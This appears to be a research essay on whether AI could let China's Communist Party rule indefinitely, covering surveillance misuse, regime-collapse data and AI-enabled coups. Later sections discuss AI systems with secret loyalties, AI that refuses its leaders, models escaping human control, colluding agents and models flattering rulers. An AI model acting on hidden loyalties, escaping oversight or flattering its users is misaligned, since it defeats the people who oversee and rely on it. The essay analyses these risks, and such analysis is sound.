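Some of the clearest examples of language models being used in political policing come from American companies, which can see how people misuse their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises one of these, a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. The operators used Anthropic's model Claude to write files on individuals, "clue reports" for investigators and daily summaries of events. Their targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Other users with links to China's police and state security used Claude against people who organise commemorations of the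 Tiananmen killings.

In a similar case, OpenAI banned the account of a person with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents, according to Human Rights in China. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo calls these operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". This suggests that a large human bureaucracy was carrying out the operations and that the user wanted ChatGPT's help with the paperwork.

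A case from Mali gives some idea of how much labour AI could save. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that one consultant there used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile phone operators and compiles files on people. Building such a system would once have needed a team.

The companies' reports can't show how common such uses are. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical, and no American company can observe a Chinese model that runs on a police force's own servers. The surveillance cases Anthropic detected all involved smaller or older types of model than its most capable ones. The reports probably reveal only a small part of what Chinese security agencies do with AI.

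Hong Kong may soon provide a more public test. In September 2026 its leader, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would analyse data from across the government in real time. A senior official said it was not for watching individuals. The group Human Rights in China points out that the plan includes a police-led platform, and that the risk depends on who can use the data, how long the government keeps it and whether anyone independent supervises the system.

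### Whether surveillance reduces unrest

The evidence so far describes what the police buy and what they say about it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of which were between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They then compared prefectures, which are usually a city and the counties around it, from one quarter to the next. Their method accounted for permanent differences between places and for changes that affected the whole country.

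When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies), the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, and more cameras too. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for the police, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether people in a particular city protest too, but it is unlikely to affect the police budget directly. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which is good evidence that unrest causes the purchases.

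Measuring the effect on later unrest is harder, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests, much as one might blame umbrellas for rain. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at how strongly each place reacted to weather that favours protest. In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*W* + *β*₃(*A* × *W*) + other factors,

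where *A* is the amount of facial recognition the local police had already bought and *W* is how much unrest the weather would lead one to expect. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, *β*₃ should be negative, because good protest weather will then matter less in places that have a lot of it.

They estimated *β*₂ at 0.92 and *β*₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one standard deviation rise in *W* increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. More facial recognition and more cameras together reduced the effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Nor did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

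This is the strongest evidence that AI helps the Party control unrest, but it has weaknesses. Although the weather is effectively random, places do not buy facial recognition at random, and those that buy a lot of it may differ in ways that the checks did not detect. The main estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the analysis, although adding controls strengthens it.

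The effect is also easy to overstate. When the weather was average, additional facial recognition had almost no estimated effect on unrest. The study shows that the technology dampens surges in unrest, which may be the moments a government fears most, but it gives much less reason to think the technology lowers the overall level of discontent or protest. News reports also miss some events, especially in a country with censorship. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and their data end before the police had language models.

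They also found that surveillance helps pay for better AI. Firms that won a police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 percent, and some of these products were for commercial customers. Unrest can therefore lead to purchases that improve the technology for controlling later unrest, although these findings don't show how much this helps the regime survive.

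### Police, informants and paperwork

Cameras can show that two people met, but usually not what they said or whether they trust each other, which a neighbour or colleague may know. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Party's surveillance depends above all on organisation and labour, including large networks of police and informants, which technology supplements rather than replaces. The Xinjiang platform fits this view well. It was among the most intrusive systems in the country, yet it needed large numbers of officials to type in details and investigate its alarms. One official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

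People also make the technology look better than it is. Public screens that displayed the faces of jaywalkers became a famous example of Chinese facial recognition, but staff had picked out the pictures by hand, according to *Global AI Ethics* (2019). The police's smart glasses worked only if a person stood still for several seconds. Facial recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the incentive to exaggerate remains. Exaggeration can also help the police, because people who believe they are always being watched may behave more cautiously.

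The human part of the system is also easier to fool. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) recounts how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm when she scanned her identity card at a shopping centre in China in the summer of 2019. She then remembered what she normally did when she left her police precinct, which was to pretend she had forgotten her card and act like a rich student from the Han majority who could not be bothered with security checks. The trick relied on guards not wanting to argue with someone who seemed important.

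Officials also introduce errors when they try to protect themselves. The Xinjiang app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and the campaign it served also detained officials it considered disloyal. Those from ethnic minorities were especially at risk. Like censors, officials had more to fear from missing a threat than from reporting a harmless person, but here their mistakes go back into the database. If a later model is trained on these records, it will learn whom frightened officials reported, which is not the same as who was dangerous. Ryan and colleagues add that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that the police had orders to follow it without question.

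Local governments also buy their own systems, often from different companies, and these don't always work together. When a phone or car disappeared from the Xinjiang platform, the official who investigated could choose "has left Xinjiang" as the reason. Human Rights Watch infers that the platform may not have been connected to systems in other provinces, which would have shown where the person was. Beijing has been trying to combine police databases since about 2000, so the problem is evidently difficult. Part of the difficulty is political, because a police bureau that shares its data also lets others see its mistakes.

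AI could ease several of these limits. A model can fill in forms, translate between incompatible databases and check an official's report against other records. Early evidence suggests that AI saves labour. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But someone still has to visit, warn or arrest the people on the list.

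In late 2022, crowds gathered in several Chinese cities, holding blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. The surveillance system did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police trace participants afterwards, even people who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer. The police visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

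## Why one-party regimes end, and which causes AI could remove

Crowds like those of 2022 bring down fewer dictators than news reports suggest. The political scientist Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of them:

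| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, where an insider is anyone in the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. This includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. But the Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 27 years after that, so figures on the removal of leaders don't show how often regimes fall.

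### How long party regimes last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group its leaders come from. If one general replaces another from the same junta, the regime continues. Iran's 1979 revolution ended one dictatorship and started another, because clerics replaced a royal family.

Researchers identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median life of 14 years. Military regimes and personal dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median life of only eight years. About 13 percent of military regimes fell each year, compared with 2 percent of monarchies.

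Party regimes last much longer than military ones. Geddes and colleagues find that party regimes last about as long as unbroken periods of undemocratic rule, which have a median length of 23 years in one dataset. If half of all party regimes fall within 23 years, and the risk is the same every year, each has roughly a 3 percent chance of falling in any given year. At that rate, about one in ten would reach the age of 77, as the Chinese Party's regime did in 2026. There have been enough party regimes that we should expect a few to last this long without any special explanation.

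The risk varies from year to year. Of the 16 communist regimes in power in 1988, only five survived the next few years, including China's. The economist Bryan Caplan, in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), considers the collapse of the Soviet bloc so interconnected that it amounts to about one observation. An average annual risk of 3 percent may therefore reflect long quiet periods and a few very dangerous years.

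The Soviet party ruled for 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, and the Chinese Party passed that mark in 2023. There is no known age at which ruling parties lose power, though people sometimes treat 74 years as a milestone. It is more useful to compare what each party did when its founding generation died, because the Chinese Party has already survived that change.

AI would have to eliminate several causes of collapse at once to make a party regime last much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that five causes each contribute 0.6 percentage points to the 3 percent yearly risk of collapse. Eliminating four of them would cut the yearly risk to 0.6 percent and raise the median life of a party regime from 23 years to about 115. A party that wanted to rule for thousands of years would have to eliminate the fifth as well.

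### Foreign intervention

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. To remove this danger, AI would have to help China deter or defeat any country that might attack it. China's nuclear weapons already provide most of this protection, so AI can add little for now.

AI could also increase the danger from other countries. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to coerce them with threats alone, without fighting. At present an American government is more likely than a Chinese one to have that advantage. Whether a lead of about eight months would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving and how quickly an army can use it, and there has been no war between AI powers to learn from. The Party would be safe from foreign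 coercion only if it had a lasting lead, or if no country could gain one.

### Death and succession

Autocrats who die in office are usually well established. The 79 who died of natural causes between 1946 and 2012 had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways, according to a study described by Good Authority, a political science site. Kendall-Taylor, in *When Dictators Die*, concludes from this research that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does little to open the way for regime change. Even personal dictatorships survive the leader's death about 80 percent of the time, because the elite has strong reasons to keep things as they are, according to a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). The Chinese Party survived Mao's death in 1976 and Deng's in 1997.

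The harder problem for a regime that wants to preserve its values is that the next leader may not share them. Caplan argues that the main totalitarian regimes, which tried to remake human nature and control nearly every part of life, were short-lived mostly by accident rather than by nature. Hitler lost a war he could have avoided. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng in effect privatised farming.

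Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The Soviet Politburo could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners in 1985 instead of choosing Mikhail Gorbachev, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

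This explanation depends heavily on a few individuals. A hardliner in 1985 would still have inherited an economy that was falling behind, and we can't know how long he would have lasted. But good policing doesn't protect a regime from a leader who decides to change the system, because that leader controls the police.

A ruler's personal safety also conflicts with the regime's. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) explains that autocrats avoid naming successors because an heir can build a following and take over early. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept control of the security council. In 2022 the successor used protests to remove him from the council and arrest some of his allies. A leader who saw this may prefer to leave the succession unsettled, even if a clear plan would be better for the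 party.

One way AI could help a ruling party is by screening candidates for private doubts. Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep a country afraid. He thought the danger came from secret sceptics inside the party. A language model can read everything an official has written, but an ambitious sceptic writes what a believer would write. Some leaders also change their minds after they take office. Caplan notes that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear, so an AI that examined him in 1985 would have had to predict decisions he may not yet have made, which no known technology can do.

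The other way is to make human successors less important. Clare imagines a dictator who gives an AI control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, and instructs it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator dies. This would require a solution to the alignment problem, a way to keep the AI's goals unchanged, and a leader willing to give up the power to revise them.

Ordinary intent alignment would not be enough to lock in a one-party regime, because an AI that does whatever the general secretary wants would also obey a general secretary like Gorbachev, and might help him push reforms past officials who would otherwise have obstructed them. Geddes and colleagues found that coercion, such as a coup, invasion or uprising, contributed to more than 60 percent of party-regime collapses. The rest resulted from elections or insiders changing the rules. Only an AI that could refuse its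 own leaders might stop them from giving up power voluntarily.

### Technology and social change

Khrushchev and Deng changed policy partly because they could see how other countries lived. Caplan considers this probably the most important reason why new leaders moderated totalitarian regimes. Senior officials travel more than anyone else, so they are among the first to lose faith. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and its neighbours eventually become strong enough to overwhelm it. Caplan points out that a world government would solve both problems for the regime, because there would be no free countries to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

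This dilemma is milder for China today. Caplan classes China since Deng as authoritarian rather than totalitarian. He thinks authoritarian regimes can allow enough contact with foreigners to keep up, because many of their citizens live reasonably well. He also thinks authoritarian rule has historically been quite durable. The Party's openness may therefore have made its rule safer but also let its values change.

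To remove social change as a threat, AI would have to recognise dangerous developments before they spread. Chinese companies already update their lists of forbidden words every week, but someone must first identify a topic as dangerous. It is much harder to predict which new product, religion or form of work will change what people want from their government. Caplan observes that a rule to avoid all change is easier to apply correctly than a rule to avoid only the changes that weaken the regime. But a country that avoided all change would fall behind its rivals.

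*AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case, in which an institution stops technological and social progress so that it never faces a situation its original values can't handle. That could work for an institution with no serious competitors. The Party in 2026 would have to give up the race in AI, which is likely to be one of the largest sources of social change in China.

### Revolt, and people who refuse orders

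Revolt becomes a more important cause of exit the longer a leader stays in power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power for at least 20 years and were in office at some point between 1992 and 2019. Death in office accounted for 31 percent of their exits, revolts for 24 percent and coups for 10 percent. Long-serving leaders have usually dealt with their rivals, but many surround themselves with people who bring them only good news, and so lose touch with the public. Xi will reach 20 years as Party leader in 2032.

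Evidence on facial recognition suggests that surveillance can make protests smaller, but a large crowd may still form. If it does, the outcome depends on whether soldiers and police obey orders.

Romania in 1989 shows how quickly obedience can break down. After riots in Timișoara, the government called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest so that the communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, could condemn the riots. The crowd turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. But protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. According to Svolik, soldiers arrested Ceaușescu within three days, and a firing squad executed him and his wife after a summary trial.

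Refusal has to be widespread to matter. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters. The Party replaced him and found other officers who would obey.

A soldier deciding whether to shoot has to consider what other soldiers will do, because refusing means prison if most of them obey, while obeying may mean a murder trial under the next government if most refuse. Soldiers may also have friends or relatives in the crowd. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that elites commonly agreed about using repression in cases where long-serving leaders died in office, which makes sense if soldiers and police watch the leadership for signs of doubt.

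The most important change AI could make to the life of a regime is to end its dependence on people, since every other method of control relies on them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they have relatives in it or fear a later trial. A machine has neither reason to refuse, and if engineers have built it to obey one authority, nobody can count on it to do so. Finnveden and colleagues point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution today can delegate work only to humans, who have goals of their own. With AGI, it could automate every task its survival requires. It could also test its machines in simulated emergencies designed to make them disobey, which no general can do with conscripts.

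Autonomous weapons alone would not end a government's dependence on people who can refuse to cooperate. A government that replaced its riot police with robots would still need people to repair the robots, supply electricity and run the communications network, and any of them could go on strike. China's army has about two million members, and its drones depend on human mechanics and supply lines. Ending that dependence altogether would take something close to AGI in the full sense, with robots that can do physical work as well as software that can do office work.

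But partial automation could help the Party a great deal. Suppose a government needs the cooperation of a million soldiers and police to suppress a national uprising, and machines reduce that number to 20,000. It can pay 20,000 people generously, house them away from the public and watch them closely. Their refusal would still be fatal to the government, but it would be much less likely.

### Splits and coups at the top

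For the 303 leaders Svolik studied, the threat usually came from colleagues. He traces this threat to the lack of an independent authority that could enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies. If the dictator starts taking more than his share of power, his allies' only real defence is to threaten to remove him. Bodies such as the Politburo Standing Committee reduce the risk of misunderstanding, because regular meetings and known rules let the allies see whether the leader is keeping to the agreement.

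AI could prevent elite splits by monitoring officials for signs of conspiracy and by making rebellion hopeless. Xi already uses investigations and purges for this purpose. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. AI could help investigators by comparing an official's movements, messages and finances, but someone has to decide what counts as disloyalty and who the investigators report to. The Party has no settled way to make an AI system loyal to the leadership as a whole when the leaders disagree.

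A leader with machines that obeyed him personally would have little reason to fear his colleagues. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a head of state might use strategic advice from AI to place loyal systems in the military and work out which systems would support a takeover. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

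In China, such a takeover could leave the Party's flag, anthem and name unchanged. But it might still end the regime by Geddes and colleagues' definition, because one man would now control decisions that had belonged to a group. Personal dictatorships have had a median life of about eight years, roughly a third of the median for party regimes. AI might help them last longer by doing the work of the institutions they lack. Even so, a tool that makes the general secretary safer wouldn't necessarily make the Party safer.

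Automation would leave fewer people able to refuse an order, but rivals could use the same tools to seize power. Someone plotting a coup today has to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them might report the plot. If machines made up much of the army, a plotter might need only the right passwords or the help of a few engineers. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, and that a group with strong cyber capabilities could take over military robots already in service. The ministries that run China's surveillance would be well placed to attempt something similar.

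The Party could require several senior leaders to approve any important command, much as some countries do with nuclear weapons. This would make it harder for one person to seize the machines. But it would also preserve the human disagreement that AI was supposed to remove, because a divided committee might fail to authorise force during an uprising. The leaders would also need to verify that the system obeyed the committee. Researchers have found hidden political training in a Chinese model by comparing it with an earlier version of itself, but a committee facing a skilled plotter might have no untampered version to compare with.

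### An economy that needs fewer people

Strikes work because strikers are hard to replace, so drivers would achieve little by striking in a city of driverless trucks. Governments also need people to pay taxes, design weapons and staff hospitals, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of the work, citizens would lose this bargaining power, perhaps permanently.

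This would probably strengthen the Party if it reached that point safely. The Gulf monarchies are a rough precedent. Several of them depend on oil rather than on their citizens' labour, and monarchies have fallen less often than any other kind of autocracy for which Geddes and colleagues report a rate. But oil didn't take away jobs that most of the population already had.

The transition could be much less stable. Millions of people might lose work within a few years, before the state had decided how to support them or built the machines to control them. Many would be educated city-dwellers who had believed official promises of development. The Party could tax the companies that own the AI and pay everyone an income, but it would then have to decide how much each person received, and people unhappy with their share would know the Party was responsible.

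The Party has about 100 million members, some of whom joined to advance their careers. If AI replaced most officials, these members would have less reason to defend the system, and the leaders would have less reason to consult them. The Party might survive as a small group of people who own the AI systems. Whether that would still be party rule depends partly on how the term is defined.

### Estimates of the chance of permanent rule

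In 2008 Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5 percent. Clare quotes Caplan's conditional estimates too:

| If | Chance |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
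| Only one country remains | 25% |

Genetic screening matters in this argument because a government could use it to produce obedient citizens and reliable successors. The low figure for a world of many countries is nearly true by definition, since a world government could hardly exist alongside them. Caplan admitted that the estimates involved guesswork, and wrote in a 2008 Econlib blog post that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

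Clare's estimate covers roughly the next century and focuses on AI. He gives a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group will then try to establish it, and a 5 percent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent. He is very unsure of all three numbers, and the last is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

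Neither estimate is about China in particular. Even if the technology were certain to arrive and the Party were certain to use it, Clare's method would still give only 5 percent. But the last step in his method is world domination, which is more than the Party would need to keep power at home. Clare separately describes a case in which the government of one large country uses AI to control its own population indefinitely, without conquering anyone. That government could buy, copy or steal the technology years after someone else invented it. He gives no separate probability for this case, which is probably the most relevant one for the Party and seems considerably more likely than world domination.

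## Whether the Party would trust advanced AI with its own security

A government can use AI to control its population indefinitely only if it is willing to depend on AI, and a party that puts its own security first has good reasons to avoid that dependence. The Party distrusts organisations it does not run. It places Party groups inside private companies and keeps the army under a commission that its own leader chairs. In 2020 the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Alibaba's Ant Group, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, then spent five years out of public view. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, cites the case as a reminder that prominence gives Chinese business leaders little protection.

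An AI system that could run a police force would be a far more dangerous rival to the Party than a businessman. The Party controls officials by promoting the loyal and investigating the rest, which would not work on an AI system because it has no career. Leaders could retrain the system or switch it off, but only if they noticed a problem and the system could not stop them. They would also have to trust the few people able to retrain it, who would be well placed to plot a coup.

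Anyone who wants to lock in Party rule faces a dilemma. Only an AI that could refuse its leaders' orders would stop a future leader like Gorbachev from ending Party rule, but such an AI would have power over the Party. The leaders might try to build one that obeys every order except one to end Party rule. But someone would have to define "ending Party rule", and the definition would bind the people who wrote it. An AI built in 1975 to protect Party rule might well have blocked Deng's market reforms, even though those reforms probably helped the Party survive.

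However, leaders also fear the people around them. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders in Svolik's data. A general secretary who trusts his engineers more than his generals might accept a risk that the rest of the Politburo would refuse. An old leader who will soon lose power anyway might care more about his legacy than about being able to change his mind.

### What the leadership says it fears

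Official statements express fears that enemies will use AI against the Party, that AI will spread the wrong ideas, and that AI will escape human control.

The most detailed statement is mainly about enemies. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published it on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's magazine. In *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, Chen (2026) bases AI policy on the comprehensive national security concept and lists six risks, beginning with politics. He writes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June, and that hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply. He calls this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", in the English of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

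Four of the other five risks also mainly concern foreign powers. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI both attacks and defends computer networks. He also warns of spies who use AI to collect data, countries that restrict China's access to technology, and AI in warfare. The remaining risk is mostly about the machines themselves and covers "black box" algorithms, poisoned training data and automated decisions that leave it unclear who is responsible.

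According to Bloomberg's report on the article, published in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Beijing's top concern is public-opinion warfare by hostile forces. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly finds that the Party worries most about losing political control. A year earlier, according to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, Chen had called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. A similar complaint is now fourth on his list. His views may not have changed, since the earlier statement was about cybersecurity in general and the list is about AI.

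A chatbot can also contradict the official account without any enemy's help, by repeating what it learned from foreign text. The rules on model output address this danger. Xi expressed a diplomatic version of the same concern at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he said that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different countries' cultures and that "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The Party uses this phrase as its alternative to the "universal values" that Document No. 9 condemns. In late September, the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, published an article by Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University. *How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) summarises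 Yang's warnings about AI that misguides people's values or flatters its users, and about AI agents that collude.

Official warnings about loss of control became more explicit during 2026. In Shanghai, Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool" that is "always under human control". In the Chinese text of his speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he added that the faster AI advances, the sooner countries must improve their safeguards against losing control of it.

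The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further on 16 November, when it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some may read the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

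There are other reasons not to read too much into the passage. Most of the essay argues for international cooperation and against American export controls, and describing AI as a shared danger supports that argument. Qing Yuan does not call for slower AI development, and even recommends using AI in risk assessment and emergency response. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of these risks. Whether they restrict projects like Zhipu's would be better evidence of how afraid they are than any essay.

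The three fears have different effects on how much the Party relies on AI. Fear of enemies is a reason to give the security services more AI, because human censors will struggle to keep up if enemies can produce rumours by machine. Fear of wrong ideas leads to stricter training, and a model that passes political tests may then seem safe enough to use more widely. Only fear of losing control is a reason to hold back, and it is the least developed of the three in the article by Chen, the security minister. As remedies, Chen proposes closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, new laws and a platform to monitor AI risks. He also wants more research into chips and software. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a "strategic industry" with innovation as its driving force and security as its baseline.

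"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. Bequelin observes that in Chinese political thinking AI is an instrument, and the Party is responsible for its effects on society. An AI that helped the police crush a strike would be under human control in this sense. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that the Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little. If the two leaders keep the promise, a fully automated army would be less likely, but policing at home need not be affected.

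### What "AI Plus" hands over

While officials warn about AI, the government is expanding its use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). That August the State Council published its plan for "AI Plus", a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, the state and daily life. The plan covers six areas, according to Cowhig: science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The governance part includes city management, public safety, law enforcement and the governance of cyberspace, where the Party does much of its work on public opinion.

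A Central Committee meeting also called for "technological empowerment for national security", according to Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*. At a Politburo study session in November 2025, Xi stressed the need for better long-term mechanisms for governing cyberspace, according to CSIS.

The programme has safeguards, at least on paper. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the State Council's guidelines call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Separate guidelines on AI agents make controllability a basic principle. The article also reports that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers use AI.

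These uses of AI delegate tasks rather than authority. A police bureau that uses AI to sort complaints has not given it the power to decide who rules China, and the bureau's chief can ignore the results. But the bureau can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding to trust it. If it stops training people to sort complaints by hand, after ten years nobody there may know how. The chief could still switch the system off, but thousands of complaints would then go unread, including any that might have warned of a riot. If courts, censors and city governments also lose the ability to work without AI, switching it off across the government would become impractical.

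The Party's concern for regime security therefore probably won't stop it from using AI in its security work, but may stop it from letting AI make the final decisions. "AI Plus" is good evidence that AI will serve the regime, but much weaker evidence that the regime's values will stop changing, because a new general secretary could use the same systems for different ends.

### The information problem

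Dictators find it hard to learn the truth because citizens hide their opinions from a government that punishes criticism, and officials hide their failures from superiors who could dismiss them. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from people who were starving.

AI can go through more evidence than any staff of officials, but *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that it could make the problem worse. Censorship and fear distort the data, and an AI trained on that data may repeat the rulers' own errors to them in a form that looks objective.

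Suppose serious unrest is building in 20 of a province's 100 counties, but nervous officials record it in only five. The government trains a model to predict unrest from these records. A model that matched the records perfectly would score 100 percent when the ministry tested it against them, but it would miss 15 of the 20 troubled counties. If the ministry then sent inspectors only to the five flagged counties, most of its new evidence would also come from those five, and the mistake could last for years.

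Surveillance can correct some of this. People may lie in a survey, but they find it harder to disguise where they go, what they buy and whom they call. Bequelin describes such data as a "providential window" that lets the state track how grievances spread and perhaps detect political views that people never express in public. He also points out that censorship in China has never aimed to be total, partly because the country needs some openness to catch up in science and technology. Even when censors delete a post, they can keep a copy for the police.

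When people are too afraid to post what they think, AI has no post to analyse. It is therefore likely to help the Party more with understanding complaints that people still make openly, such as those about a polluting factory, than with learning whether they want the Party to rule. Their everyday behaviour may not reveal this either, since someone who shops, works and travels normally might be loyal, indifferent or waiting for a chance to protest.

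#### Models for the rulers' own use

One reply is that the Party's leaders don't have to use the censored models they give the public. Chinese rules exempt AI that an organization develops for internal use, and engineers have already removed much of the censorship from DeepSeek-R1. The Party has also long produced "internal reference" reports, which give officials news that ordinary readers can't see. An uncensored model could serve the same purpose, without the incentive officials have to hide bad news to protect their careers. Outsiders do not know how much the leadership already uses such models.

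The reply works best against censorship of the training text. A model for senior officials could read banned books, foreign newspapers and deleted posts. It would still rely on what citizens were willing to reveal, and on false harvest figures if no others were available.

The Party would also have to decide who could use the model. If only the Standing Committee had access, most of the state would keep working with worse information. If every county official had access, many thousands of people could ask why one-party states fail and get a frank answer, and the Party already fears officials who lose faith.

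The leader would still depend on the people who build and run the model. An engineer might alter the system rather than let its output show the general secretary that his favourite policy has failed. Even without such interference, an uncensored model could give flattering answers, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

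Poor information weakens lock-in by making fatal mistakes more likely, such as failing to see a revolt coming. But it also strengthens lock-in by protecting beliefs from evidence that might change them. Khrushchev and Deng might have seen less reason to change course if an AI had always confirmed the official account.

### Whether ideological control costs capability

If political control made Chinese AI much worse, the Party would have to choose between ideological security and more capable AI. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called an older version of this choice the "king's dilemma". A ruler who keeps tight control holds back innovation and growth, but loosening it may release forces that bring down the regime.

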